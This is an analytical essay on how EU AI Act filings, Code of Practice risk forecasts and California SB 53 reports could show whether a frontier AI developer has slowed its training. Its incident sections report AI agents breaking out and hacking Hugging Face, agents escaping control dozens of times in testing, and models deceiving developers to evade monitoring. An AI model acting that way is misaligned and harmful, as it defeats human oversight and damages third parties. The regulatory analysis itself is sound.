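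In principle, then, an official could reconstruct how a model had changed. But signatories promise to supply requested information in its most up-to-date form, so the AI Office would have to ask specifically for older versions. The code also limits requests to what is strictly necessary for the AI Office's tasks under the Act at the time of the request, and watching for a slowdown is not obviously one of them.

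The Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, whatever the provider names the results. A developer that released several improved versions after further post-training could therefore update one document several times. If the compute entry rose from 5.0 × 10²⁵ to 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the difference would be the compute added since the previous version. This would be a useful record of post-training, which product names and dates do not provide.

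### What the public summary reveals about scale

The training-content summary is the only document under Article 53 that a provider must publish. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers describe their data sources, give the month of the latest data they collected and state when they put the model on the EU market, but they do not disclose compute.

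Providers report the amount of text in their training data by choosing one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and even a small model can reach the highest. One example in the Commission's guidelines has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, just over 1% of the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable. A frontier model trained with a thousand times as much compute could fall in the same range. Maynard, who compiled a dataset of the summaries, concludes that their design limits what any one of them can reveal, and that any value comes from comparing them.

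The dates are a little more informative. If a developer's new model has a later data cut-off than its last one, the developer has trained on new data, though possibly only a small amount in post-training. If a provider keeps training a released model on additional data that changes the summary, the template requires it to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. This is the closest that Article 53's documents come to a regular schedule. A provider can use one summary for several models if the contents would be identical.

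Providers were slow to publish these summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began and Google released Gemini 3 that November, both with only brief descriptions of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. The count has since risen to 80, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but for which it found none.

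The summaries leave gaps in the record of a single developer's models. For Anthropic's Opus models, the tracker lists summaries for versions 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, but not 4.5 or 4.6. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, it lists one for Luna, but not for Sol or Terra. AI Accountability Lab's August report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), criticises Google for using one document for a whole family of models despite significant differences between them. It also objects to wording such as Anthropic's "some data was collected up to" a certain date. Such wording makes even the data cut-off weaker evidence.

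### When the duties begin

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The Commission's examples include offering the model through a programming interface, as a download, in a chatbot or on a customer's own computers, so a preview for a few European customers would presumably count. A developer could stay outside the rules by supplying a model only outside the EU. But if another company then built the model into a product for the EU, the developer would become responsible for the model unless the developer had clearly excluded its use there.

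The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider that later releases such a model must document its earlier training, so the exclusion only delays that record. There may never be a record for a model that the provider doesn't release.

Internal use can sometimes count as placing a model on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does if the use is essential to supplying a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, states, based on one of the Act's recitals, that the rules do not apply to purely internal processes that meet neither condition. An unreleased model that handled European customers' complaints could well be covered.

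It is less clear whether this includes a model that helps build its successor. An official could argue that a company's products depend on a model that writes most of the company's code, as Anthropic says Claude does. The company could reply that it can still supply its existing products without the new model, and that work on future products is research and development. The company's answer seems stronger, at least for a model that only runs experiments or writes research code. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

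Models already on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. This makes a slowdown harder to detect, because those models would provide the baseline. The Commission treats later versions from the same pretraining run as the same model, so the extension can also cover a version released in 2026. That might explain some of the missing summaries, but outsiders often cannot tell which pretraining run a version came from. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

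The EU amended the Act just before then through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on July 24, 2026, and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postpones the rules for many high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 and expands the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Omnibus did not change Article 53. The European Commission's consolidated text marks the Omnibus's amendments and shows none in that article.

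### Comparing successive models

If the AI Office obtained the forms for two successive models, each from its own pretraining run, it could calculate how much the developer's training compute had grown between them and whether the developer had used more chips or trained for longer. It would need the form for a third such model to tell whether that growth had slowed.

A developer might release three models a year apart and report training compute of 4.0 × 10²⁵, 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Annual growth would appear to have slowed from threefold to twofold. But if the true figure for the middle model were 20% lower, at 0.96 × 10²⁶, growth would have risen slightly, from 2.4-fold to 2.5-fold. The Commission's 30% margin allows an error of that size. The AI Office would have to examine how the developer had made each estimate before treating the apparent slowdown as real.

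The form records when the provider released the model and how long training lasted, but has no field for when training began or ended. Even accurate compute figures would therefore have to be dated by the model's release. If the developer finished its third model on time but held it back for six months, its growth in compute would be spread over a longer period and look slower, so the delay would be hard to distinguish from slower development.

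The form also has no field for test scores, so it would not show how much improvements in algorithms had made up for slower growth in compute. The three forms might still be some evidence of slowing, especially if the descriptions of training mentioned no important new methods. But a developer that had not slowed could quite easily report the same figures, so the likelihood ratio is probably not much above 1.

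If the developer never releases its next model, the series of forms stops. This would happen whether the developer had stopped training or was keeping its newest model for research, so the documentation required by Article 53 cannot distinguish the two. For the most capable models, a separate notice to the Commission can be due before training ends.

An unreleased model can make a developer appear to be shrinking its training runs. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then trains a second with 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and keeps it for internal use. It then trains a smaller model to imitate the second, a technique called distillation, using 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and releases the smaller model. The guidelines let the developer leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The forms for the two released models would show a 20% fall in training compute, although the developer's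 largest run had grown fivefold.

The public template has a field for the provider's own unreleased models that it used to generate synthetic training data, and the form has a similar entry. If the developer used the larger model this way, a careful reader could learn that it existed, but probably not how large it was or when the developer trained it. Neither document has a field for a model used only to write code and plan experiments.

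## The EU's notices and safety reports for models with systemic risk

Developers of the most capable models have extra duties under the AI Act, two of which could fill gaps in the documentation that every provider must keep. A developer must notify the European Commission once it knows that a training run will pass a compute threshold, which can be before training starts. If it has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, it must also forecast when it will have a more dangerous model than any it has now. If the developer then moves the forecast to a later date, it may have slowed, though the date can also change for reasons unrelated to its pace.

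### Which models the extra duties cover

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros at the time.

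Providers count compute for this threshold as the European Commission's guidelines describe, including post-training and private synthetic data but not exploratory research. If a developer builds a model by combining the weights of earlier ones, it must include the compute used to train those too. It can leave out auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during post-training. An operation counts as one operation whatever its numerical precision, so switching to cheaper 8-bit arithmetic does not lower the total. For a developer that tracks its chips, the calculation is:

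training compute = number of chips × seconds in use × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

Training compute is currently almost the only thing that triggers a notice. When a developer distils a larger model into a smaller one, the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The developer could therefore release a distilled model that took 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP without notifying the Commission, even if that model was among the most advanced in the world. The Commission could still designate the distilled model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers.

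A provider can also contest the presumption by arguing that its model is above the threshold but not among the most advanced. Under the guidelines, it should support this with actual or forecast test results, and the level of capability that counts as most advanced rises as models improve. A developer that had slowed while its rivals kept advancing could eventually make this argument truthfully, and if the Commission accepted it, that would be fair evidence that the model was behind the frontier. But a developer that had not slowed could say the same of a small, cheap model released alongside its best one. And if all the leading developers slowed together, none of them would fall behind, so the argument would not help verify a joint slowdown.

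### A notice that can come before training

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The Digital Omnibus apparently did not change this procedure, since the European Commission's *Article 52* page shows no amendments to it.

The second trigger matters more for detecting a slowdown. Developers plan large runs and reserve chips for them well ahead, so the guidelines expect them to estimate a model's total compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the two-week notice period begins then. A developer that makes its estimate on March 1 for a run starting on April 1 should notify the Commission by March 15. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking compute, because post-training could push the model over later.

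The notice is short. Under the guidelines, it should include in particular the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method behind the estimate. It does not have to say when the run will start or how long it will last. Under the quarterly notices that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, a developer that postponed a run would have had to update its reported plans in a later notice. The EU's procedure requires no such update, so a developer could postpone a run by six months without reporting the delay.

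A developer may not have to notify the Commission of a model intended only for internal use. When the duties began in August 2025, the guidelines called for a notice from companies that were training or planning a model with systemic risk "with a view to placing the model on the market". On that reading, a developer planning a model purely for its own research would owe no notice unless it later decided to market the model. The Commission might then first learn of the training run long after it had finished.

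### Why one notice says little about a developer far above the threshold

A developer whose last model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train used 50 times the threshold, so it would have to shrink its next run by 98% to avoid having to notify. It is almost equally likely to file a notice whether it has kept growing its runs or has cut them by half or even nine-tenths. The existence of a notice is therefore almost no evidence of whether the developer has slowed (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

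The threshold is also very low for the hardware that developers now use. By the formula above, 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, roughly the size of cluster that the US rules would have covered, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the same cluster would take 145 days and pass the threshold on the third day.

The estimate in a notice is more useful than the notice's existence. The Commission treats everything that comes from one large pretraining run as a single model, so each notice should correspond to a separate run. Comparing their estimates would show whether the runs were getting bigger, and the time between notices would show roughly how often the developer began a new one. However, a developer that shifted its effort to post-training would send fewer notices even if its models were improving faster than before.

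An official could also compare the notice with what the developer later releases. Suppose a notice estimates 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the documentation at release gives 1.5 × 10²⁶. The second figure is half the first, and the 30% margin on each is too small to explain the gap. The developer must have cut the run short or redesigned it. If the model never reached the market, the Commission would have a record that it was planned and a reason to ask what happened to it.

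Outsiders see much less. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. A rival could count the models on the list but would not find their compute estimates.

### The framework and the model report

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. A company that signs the chapter must write two main documents: a framework describing how it assesses and manages severe risks across all its models, and a model report, in which it applies the framework to one model and explains why it thinks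 the risks are acceptable.

| Document | When it is due | What bears on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Notice under Article 52 | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Expected training compute |
| Framework | Final within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release; to the AI Office within five business days after that | Forecasts of when the company will reach higher risk tiers |
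| Framework update | After a review, at least every 12 months from release; to the AI Office within five business days of approval | Revised forecasts and the reasons for changes |
| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | Test results, new methods and plans for the next six months |
| Model report update | At least every six months for the company's most capable released models, with exceptions | Changes in any of these |

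### Forecasts of the next risk tier

The framework has to divide each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. For cyberattacks, one tier might cover models that help a novice write simple malware, and the next might cover models that can break into a well-defended network unaided. The tiers have to be measurable, and they must include at least one that none of the company's models has reached yet.

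For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The chapter requires tiers for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each signatory should therefore have at least four such forecasts. METR (2025) includes a section for them, "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", in its template framework for developers.

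These forecasts are the closest thing in EU law to a statement of how fast a developer expects to progress. They concern capability, which the documentation form largely ignores, and the developer makes them before any slowdown, so they provide a baseline. They also concern when the company will have a model, which may be long before it releases one. The chapter says that the framework should take into account models that a company is developing or using, as well as those it sells. A company could object that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research. But a forecast that left out the company's own unreleased models would seem incomplete, since it is meant to cover the models the company will have.

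The loss-of-control forecast may be the most informative. Samwald and colleagues count models that autonomously create or improve other AI models as a source of this risk. If a developer defined its next tier as the ability to automate most AI research, its forecast would give the date when it expected its own progress to speed up sharply.

### What else could move the date

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer expects to reach its next cyber tier in January 2028. In July 2027 it moves the date to July 2028, so the tier is still 12 months away. The developer may have made no progress for six months and expect to return to its old pace. It may have progressed as planned but expect to move at half that pace from July. Or its pace may not have changed, and it may have discovered that the tier was 18 months away in January instead of 12. Only the last explanation involves no slowing, and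 the dates alone cannot rule it out.

The forecast date can also move later when a developer makes progress, because the forecast always refers to the first tier beyond those that the company's models have already reached. If a developer reaches its third tier six months early, its next framework will give a date for the fourth, which may be two years away. Anyone who compared only the dates would mistake this rapid progress for a delay.

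A forecast can also move later because of how the tiers are defined. The company writes them, so it can make the next one harder to reach. Tiers can also depend on a model's behavioural tendencies or estimated risk as well as its capabilities, so a developer could push back its forecast because its models had become better behaved, even if their capabilities were improving as fast as ever. Better tests may show that the current model was weaker than it looked. The chapter also lets companies use surveys and joint forecasts made with other providers. If three developers move their dates because they all rely on the same survey, that is one piece of evidence about the industry and little evidence about any one of them.

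Some of these explanations are easy to check. Every update to a framework has to include a log of what changed and why, with a version number and date, so an official could see whether the company had redefined a tier. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of developers that have slowed push a forecast back, and so do 35% of those that have not. A delay is then twice as likely from a developer that has slowed, and an observer who initially put the probability of slowing at 20% should raise it to 33%. Now suppose that the official counts only delays where the tier and the tests stayed the same, and that 60% of slowed developers and 12% of the others report one. Such a delay is five times as likely from a developer that has slowed, and the observer should move from 20% to 56%. That would be enough for a developer with as much to gain as to lose by slowing itself, but not for one with three times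 as much to lose as to gain.

The assumptions behind a forecast may be more useful than the date it gives. A developer might say in one version that it expects its training compute to triple within a year, and in the next that it expects no growth. Officials could compare those statements with its Article 52 notices and chip purchases. Nobody outside the company can easily test its opinion about when a model will be able to break into a network.

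The timing of updates makes a slowdown harder to detect. A company must review its framework early if it has grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate or that the company is not following it. The chapter's examples all involve worsening risks, such as an accident or an unexpected jump in capability. A company that deliberately slows has reduced its risks, so it could probably wait for the annual review. The chapter also requires companies to keep the framework's contents up to date, which could support an earlier correction, but a developer that slowed in February could plausibly leave its old forecast in place until December.

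A developer is also not bound by its forecast. The chapter says that the AI Office will treat information about a company's future plans as "subject to change". This is reasonable, since companies would otherwise refuse to predict anything, but it also makes misleading revisions easy. A developer that wanted to look slow could add a year to each date and cite greater uncertainty. It could also avoid awkward questions by giving a range such as 2027 to 2030 and keeping it unchanged whatever happened.

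The public may never see the dates, because signatories publish only a summary of the framework and can remove sensitive commercial information from it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is both this summary and the framework that California requires.

### What the model report adds

The model report contains the test scores that the documentation form lacks. A company has to provide all results relevant to the model's systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare the results with human scores where it can. If it used the same tests for three successive models, the AI Office would have the three dated measurements it needs to tell whether the pace had changed. The tests would cover dangerous abilities rather than general ones, though the two overlap substantially in areas such as hacking and autonomous research.

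The report must also cover anything about the model's development that materially changes the wider risks. The chapter's examples include new architectures that greatly improve computational efficiency and newly discovered relationships between compute and performance. This partly addresses the problem of developers that train with less compute but better algorithms. But the duty applies only when the developer finds something, so a report that mentions no breakthrough could mean that there was none or that the company did not think it important enough to include.

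Companies must describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including in developing other models. They must also outline the techniques and assets they will use to improve the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ from current ones. An official could compare each outline with the next report to see how much of the plan the company had carried out. A developer that had stopped using AI agents in its research would have to change both descriptions. But the chapter requires only high-level accounts, so a developer that had halved its use of agents might not have to change either description.

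A company can skip the six-monthly update if its model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. A developer that skips an update may therefore have stopped improving its model or be about to replace it. The AI Office would soon find out which, because a replacement would need its own report.

A company can also skip the update if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already gone through the process. One condition is that the model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, apart from minor differences. If a company claimed this for its flagship model several times in a row, that would be good evidence that its released models had stopped improving in the areas tested, but it would not be evidence about its unreleased models.

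Signatories must also run lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, including during training, and keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations that the AI Office can request. These records could show how quickly capability rose during a single training run. But an official would have to know to ask for them, and the company could dispute that the duty applies to a model that never reaches the market.

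### Reports of serious incidents

The incident reports could reveal a pause, although they were not meant to show a developer's pace. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. In the first report, the company must state what it has done or intends to do in response. If the July 2026 breakout by OpenAI's agents counted as a serious incident, and the company's training pause was part of its response, OpenAI would have had to report the pause. It would also have had to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and these might have shown when training resumed.

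*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. It asked how many there were, how they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the reported questions is about the pace of development, though the companies could mention a slower training schedule in their answers.

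### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must produce the forecasts and model reports but can choose how to meet the Act's documentation and copyright duties.

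Meta refused to sign any of the code, claiming that it restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the original list of signatories, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are still missing from the current one. These omissions are serious for anyone trying to verify a slowdown across the industry, because these are the competitors the American signatories are likely to worry about.

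The Act still binds companies that supply models in the EU but have not signed the code. They owe the same Article 52 notices and have the same four duties under Article 55. According to the European Commission's guidelines, they have to report the measures they use instead of the code's and should explain why these are adequate, for instance by comparing the two sets in detail. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

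But none of the four duties in Article 55 mentions a forecast. The duty to estimate when a company will reach the next risk tier comes from the code, so Meta could argue that it manages its risks adequately without one. The duty may not last even for signatories, because the guidelines describe the code as a temporary tool until the EU has harmonised technical standards. After that, the forecasts would continue only if the standards required them.

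## California's frontier transparency law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is mandatory, whereas the EU gets a forecast of a developer's next dangerous model only if the developer has signed a voluntary code. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers do not have to tell California how much compute they use or when they train their models, so the state gets fewer numbers than the EU's AI Office can demand. But large developers must regularly send the state summaries about risks from models that their own staff use, including unreleased ones. They must also follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that wrote a promise to slow into its framework might have a legal duty to keep it.

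### Which developers and models the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) or other material changes. A model pretrained with 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations therefore qualifies as a frontier model if its developer uses another 0.4 × 10²⁶ for post-training.

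In the law's sense, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties:

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
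| Framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
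| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |

Unlike the EU, California does not require developers to give notice of an upcoming large training run. A developer can acquire duties as soon as training starts, but it does not have to tell anyone that training has started.

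The revenue test could exempt a secret effort from some of the law's requirements. A company funded by investors and with no revenue could train the largest model in the world and use it only for its own research. The law would not require it to produce a framework or a summary of risks from internal use. The best-known developers all earn far more than $500 million, so this gap matters mainly for newcomers.

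As with Biden's order, better methods can bring a powerful model below the compute threshold. In the earlier example, a developer keeps a model trained with 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for internal use and releases a distilled model that took 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. California requires no transparency report for the distilled model because it is below the threshold. The internal model is a frontier model, so if the developer assesses the catastrophic risks of using it internally, the state should receive a summary of the assessment.

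The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company or model meets them. Outsiders often can't do so now, because no developer has to publish its compute figure.

### What a developer publishes with each model

A developer deploys a model, in the law's terms, when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The transparency report due at that point must contain:

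- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
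- the other steps it took to follow its framework

Neither list includes training compute, training dates or research spending. The only date listed is the release date, which a developer would normally announce anyway.

The assessment results come closest to a measure of pace. If a developer published scores from the same hacking test for three successive models, anyone could check whether improvement had slowed. But a developer doesn't have to repeat a test or publish a score. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly (2025) notes that the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A developer could probably summarise its results by saying that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold. It could say the same about the next model, whether that model had improved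 only slightly or had improved greatly but remained just below the threshold.

Counting the reports would not help much either. Each developer's framework explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer that raised that threshold would publish fewer reports even if its development had not slowed.

### How filings from 2026 compare with the minimum

A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reviews risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside assessors. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such a document by December 2025, before California's requirement took effect.

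OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers more kinds of risk than California requires. According to Aesop Academy (2026), it covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. SB 53 does not list manipulation as a separate category, and OpenAI presumably included it because the EU's code requires it. The code also requires forecasts of the next risk tier, which California does not, and these would be more useful for judging pace.

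Anthropic's framework exceeds the minimum in a different way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls it comparatively detailed and credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. California only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties. The index also praises Anthropic's tests of whether its models can carry out AI research on their own. SB 53 doesn't require these tests, though they are among the most relevant to the pace of development. If several new models in a row scored no higher on them, that would suggest the models were not getting much better at helping to build their successors.

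The index is more critical of the five leading American companies' frameworks in general, describing them as having "weak teeth" and sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds. Without a number, an outsider cannot tell how far a model is from a threshold, or how much closer it is than the previous model.

OpenAI's safety report for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, records a change in capability. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first model that OpenAI placed in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI also reported that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, though it admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies. If OpenAI later reported that a model had shown this autonomy, an outsider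 would have a second date, but the two dates would refer to different abilities, so they would not show how fast capabilities were improving.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 requires one regular report that covers unreleased models. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. The law does not define "reasonable" or require the office's approval of the schedule.

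The calendar schedule is valuable because the summaries fall due whether or not the developer releases anything. If a developer doesn't release its next model, California's summaries should continue, unlike the EU's documentation forms, and should cover the new model if the developer has assessed it.

The law specifies almost nothing about what a summary contains. A developer does not have to name the models, say when staff began using them or give their test scores. The word "any" also suggests that a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send. The duty to make one comes indirectly, through the framework, which must set out the assessments and safeguards the company has in place before it uses a model extensively internally (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer whose framework promised an assessment of every new model at that point would gradually give the state a list of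 its main internal models. If another developer assessed all its internal models together once a year, its summaries might not distinguish between them.

The definition of catastrophic risk further narrows what the summaries must cover. A model that doubled the speed of a company's research would not in itself be a catastrophic risk, so the developer would have to mention the speed-up only if its assessment treated faster research as a step towards one of the listed disasters, such as a model evading control. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) acknowledges that California will still need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

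To be good evidence about pace, each summary would have to say when staff gained access to the developer's best model and how it scored on tests that stayed the same from one summary to the next. An estimate of how much the model speeds up research would also help, since a developer can slow by using AI less. Suppose that a developer volunteered the length of software task its best internal model could complete. The length doubles every four months until July 1, when the developer halves its pace and the doubling time becomes eight months:

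| Date of summary | Task length | Growth since the last summary |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 16 hours | |
| April 1 | 27 hours | 68% |
| July 1 | 45 hours | 68% |
| October 1 | 59 hours | 30% |
| January 1 | 76 hours | 30% |

With quarterly summaries, an official could suspect a slowdown in October. If the developer had chosen an annual schedule, the official would see only the first and last figures, a 4.8-fold increase, and would also need the previous January's figure to see that growth had fallen from eightfold a year. Real figures would be less regular, because models improve in jumps and test scores are noisy, so an official might want several slow quarters before drawing a conclusion. An annual schedule would take years to provide as many data points.

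The summaries that developers actually send may contain no such information. They are confidential, and the law requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries.

### Incident reports

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
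- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The state's reporting form must have fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Unlike the EU's code, the law does not require developers to describe their response, so a developer that stopped training after an incident could leave that out.

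In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI therefore did not have to tell the office about the hack or the training pause that followed.

The state has learned of other incidents through an investigation by its Attorney General. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted to the office during that investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

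### Could the law enforce a promise to slow?

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. It faces a fine if it breaks the framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following it. Before SB 53, a company could more easily publish a safety policy and then ignore it. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that when Anthropic released its plan for complying with the law, it said developers' transparency commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly later". The same mechanism might also work for a promise to slow down.

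Suppose a developer added a rule to its framework that it would not use a new frontier model for AI research until 60 days after training, so that it could test whether the model might evade control. The rule clearly fits SB 53's definition of a framework as a set of protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. If the developer broke the rule, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for the breach, and another if the developer had claimed to be complying. A cap on training compute could work the same way if the developer presented it as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. A promise to slow down that had no stated connection to such risks might not belong in a framework.

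Legal force should make the promise better evidence, because a developer that doesn't intend to slow has more reason not to make it. Suppose 80% of developers that were slowing would adopt such a rule and keep it in place. If 40% of the others would do the same as a bluff, the likelihood ratio is 2, and an observer who initially saw a 20% chance that the developer was slowing would raise it to 33%. If fear of prosecution cut the share that would bluff to 10%, the ratio would be 8 and the observer's estimate would rise to 67%. That would be enough to justify slowing in return for a developer with as much to gain as to lose by doing so. The developer with three times as much to lose needs a ratio above 12, which requires that fewer than one in 15 of the developers that weren't slowing would bluff.

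SB 53 makes a developer follow its framework for legal compliance. According to TensorFeed, Anthropic and OpenAI each keep that framework separate from a voluntary safety policy, which they can revise whenever they like. A promise in the voluntary policy, or in an essay by the chief executive, is probably not part of the framework. The law also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, but a sincere promise that the company later drops was not false when the company made it.

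Whether a developer has complied can also depend on how its own policy is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's policy required for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan reported that OpenAI called the policy's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the original wording did not look ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

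If companies and their critics can disagree about when a written safeguard applies, they would also disagree about a promise to "develop AI at a responsible pace". A promise to slow down would need dates and quantities, such as a commitment to do no training run above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before July 1, 2027. Even the 60-day rule would need a definition of when training ends, because developers can keep adjusting a model for months.

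### How a developer could withdraw the promise

A developer can change its framework at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but nobody has to approve either. The law sets no standard for the justification, so a developer could presumably say that its competitors did not slow. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

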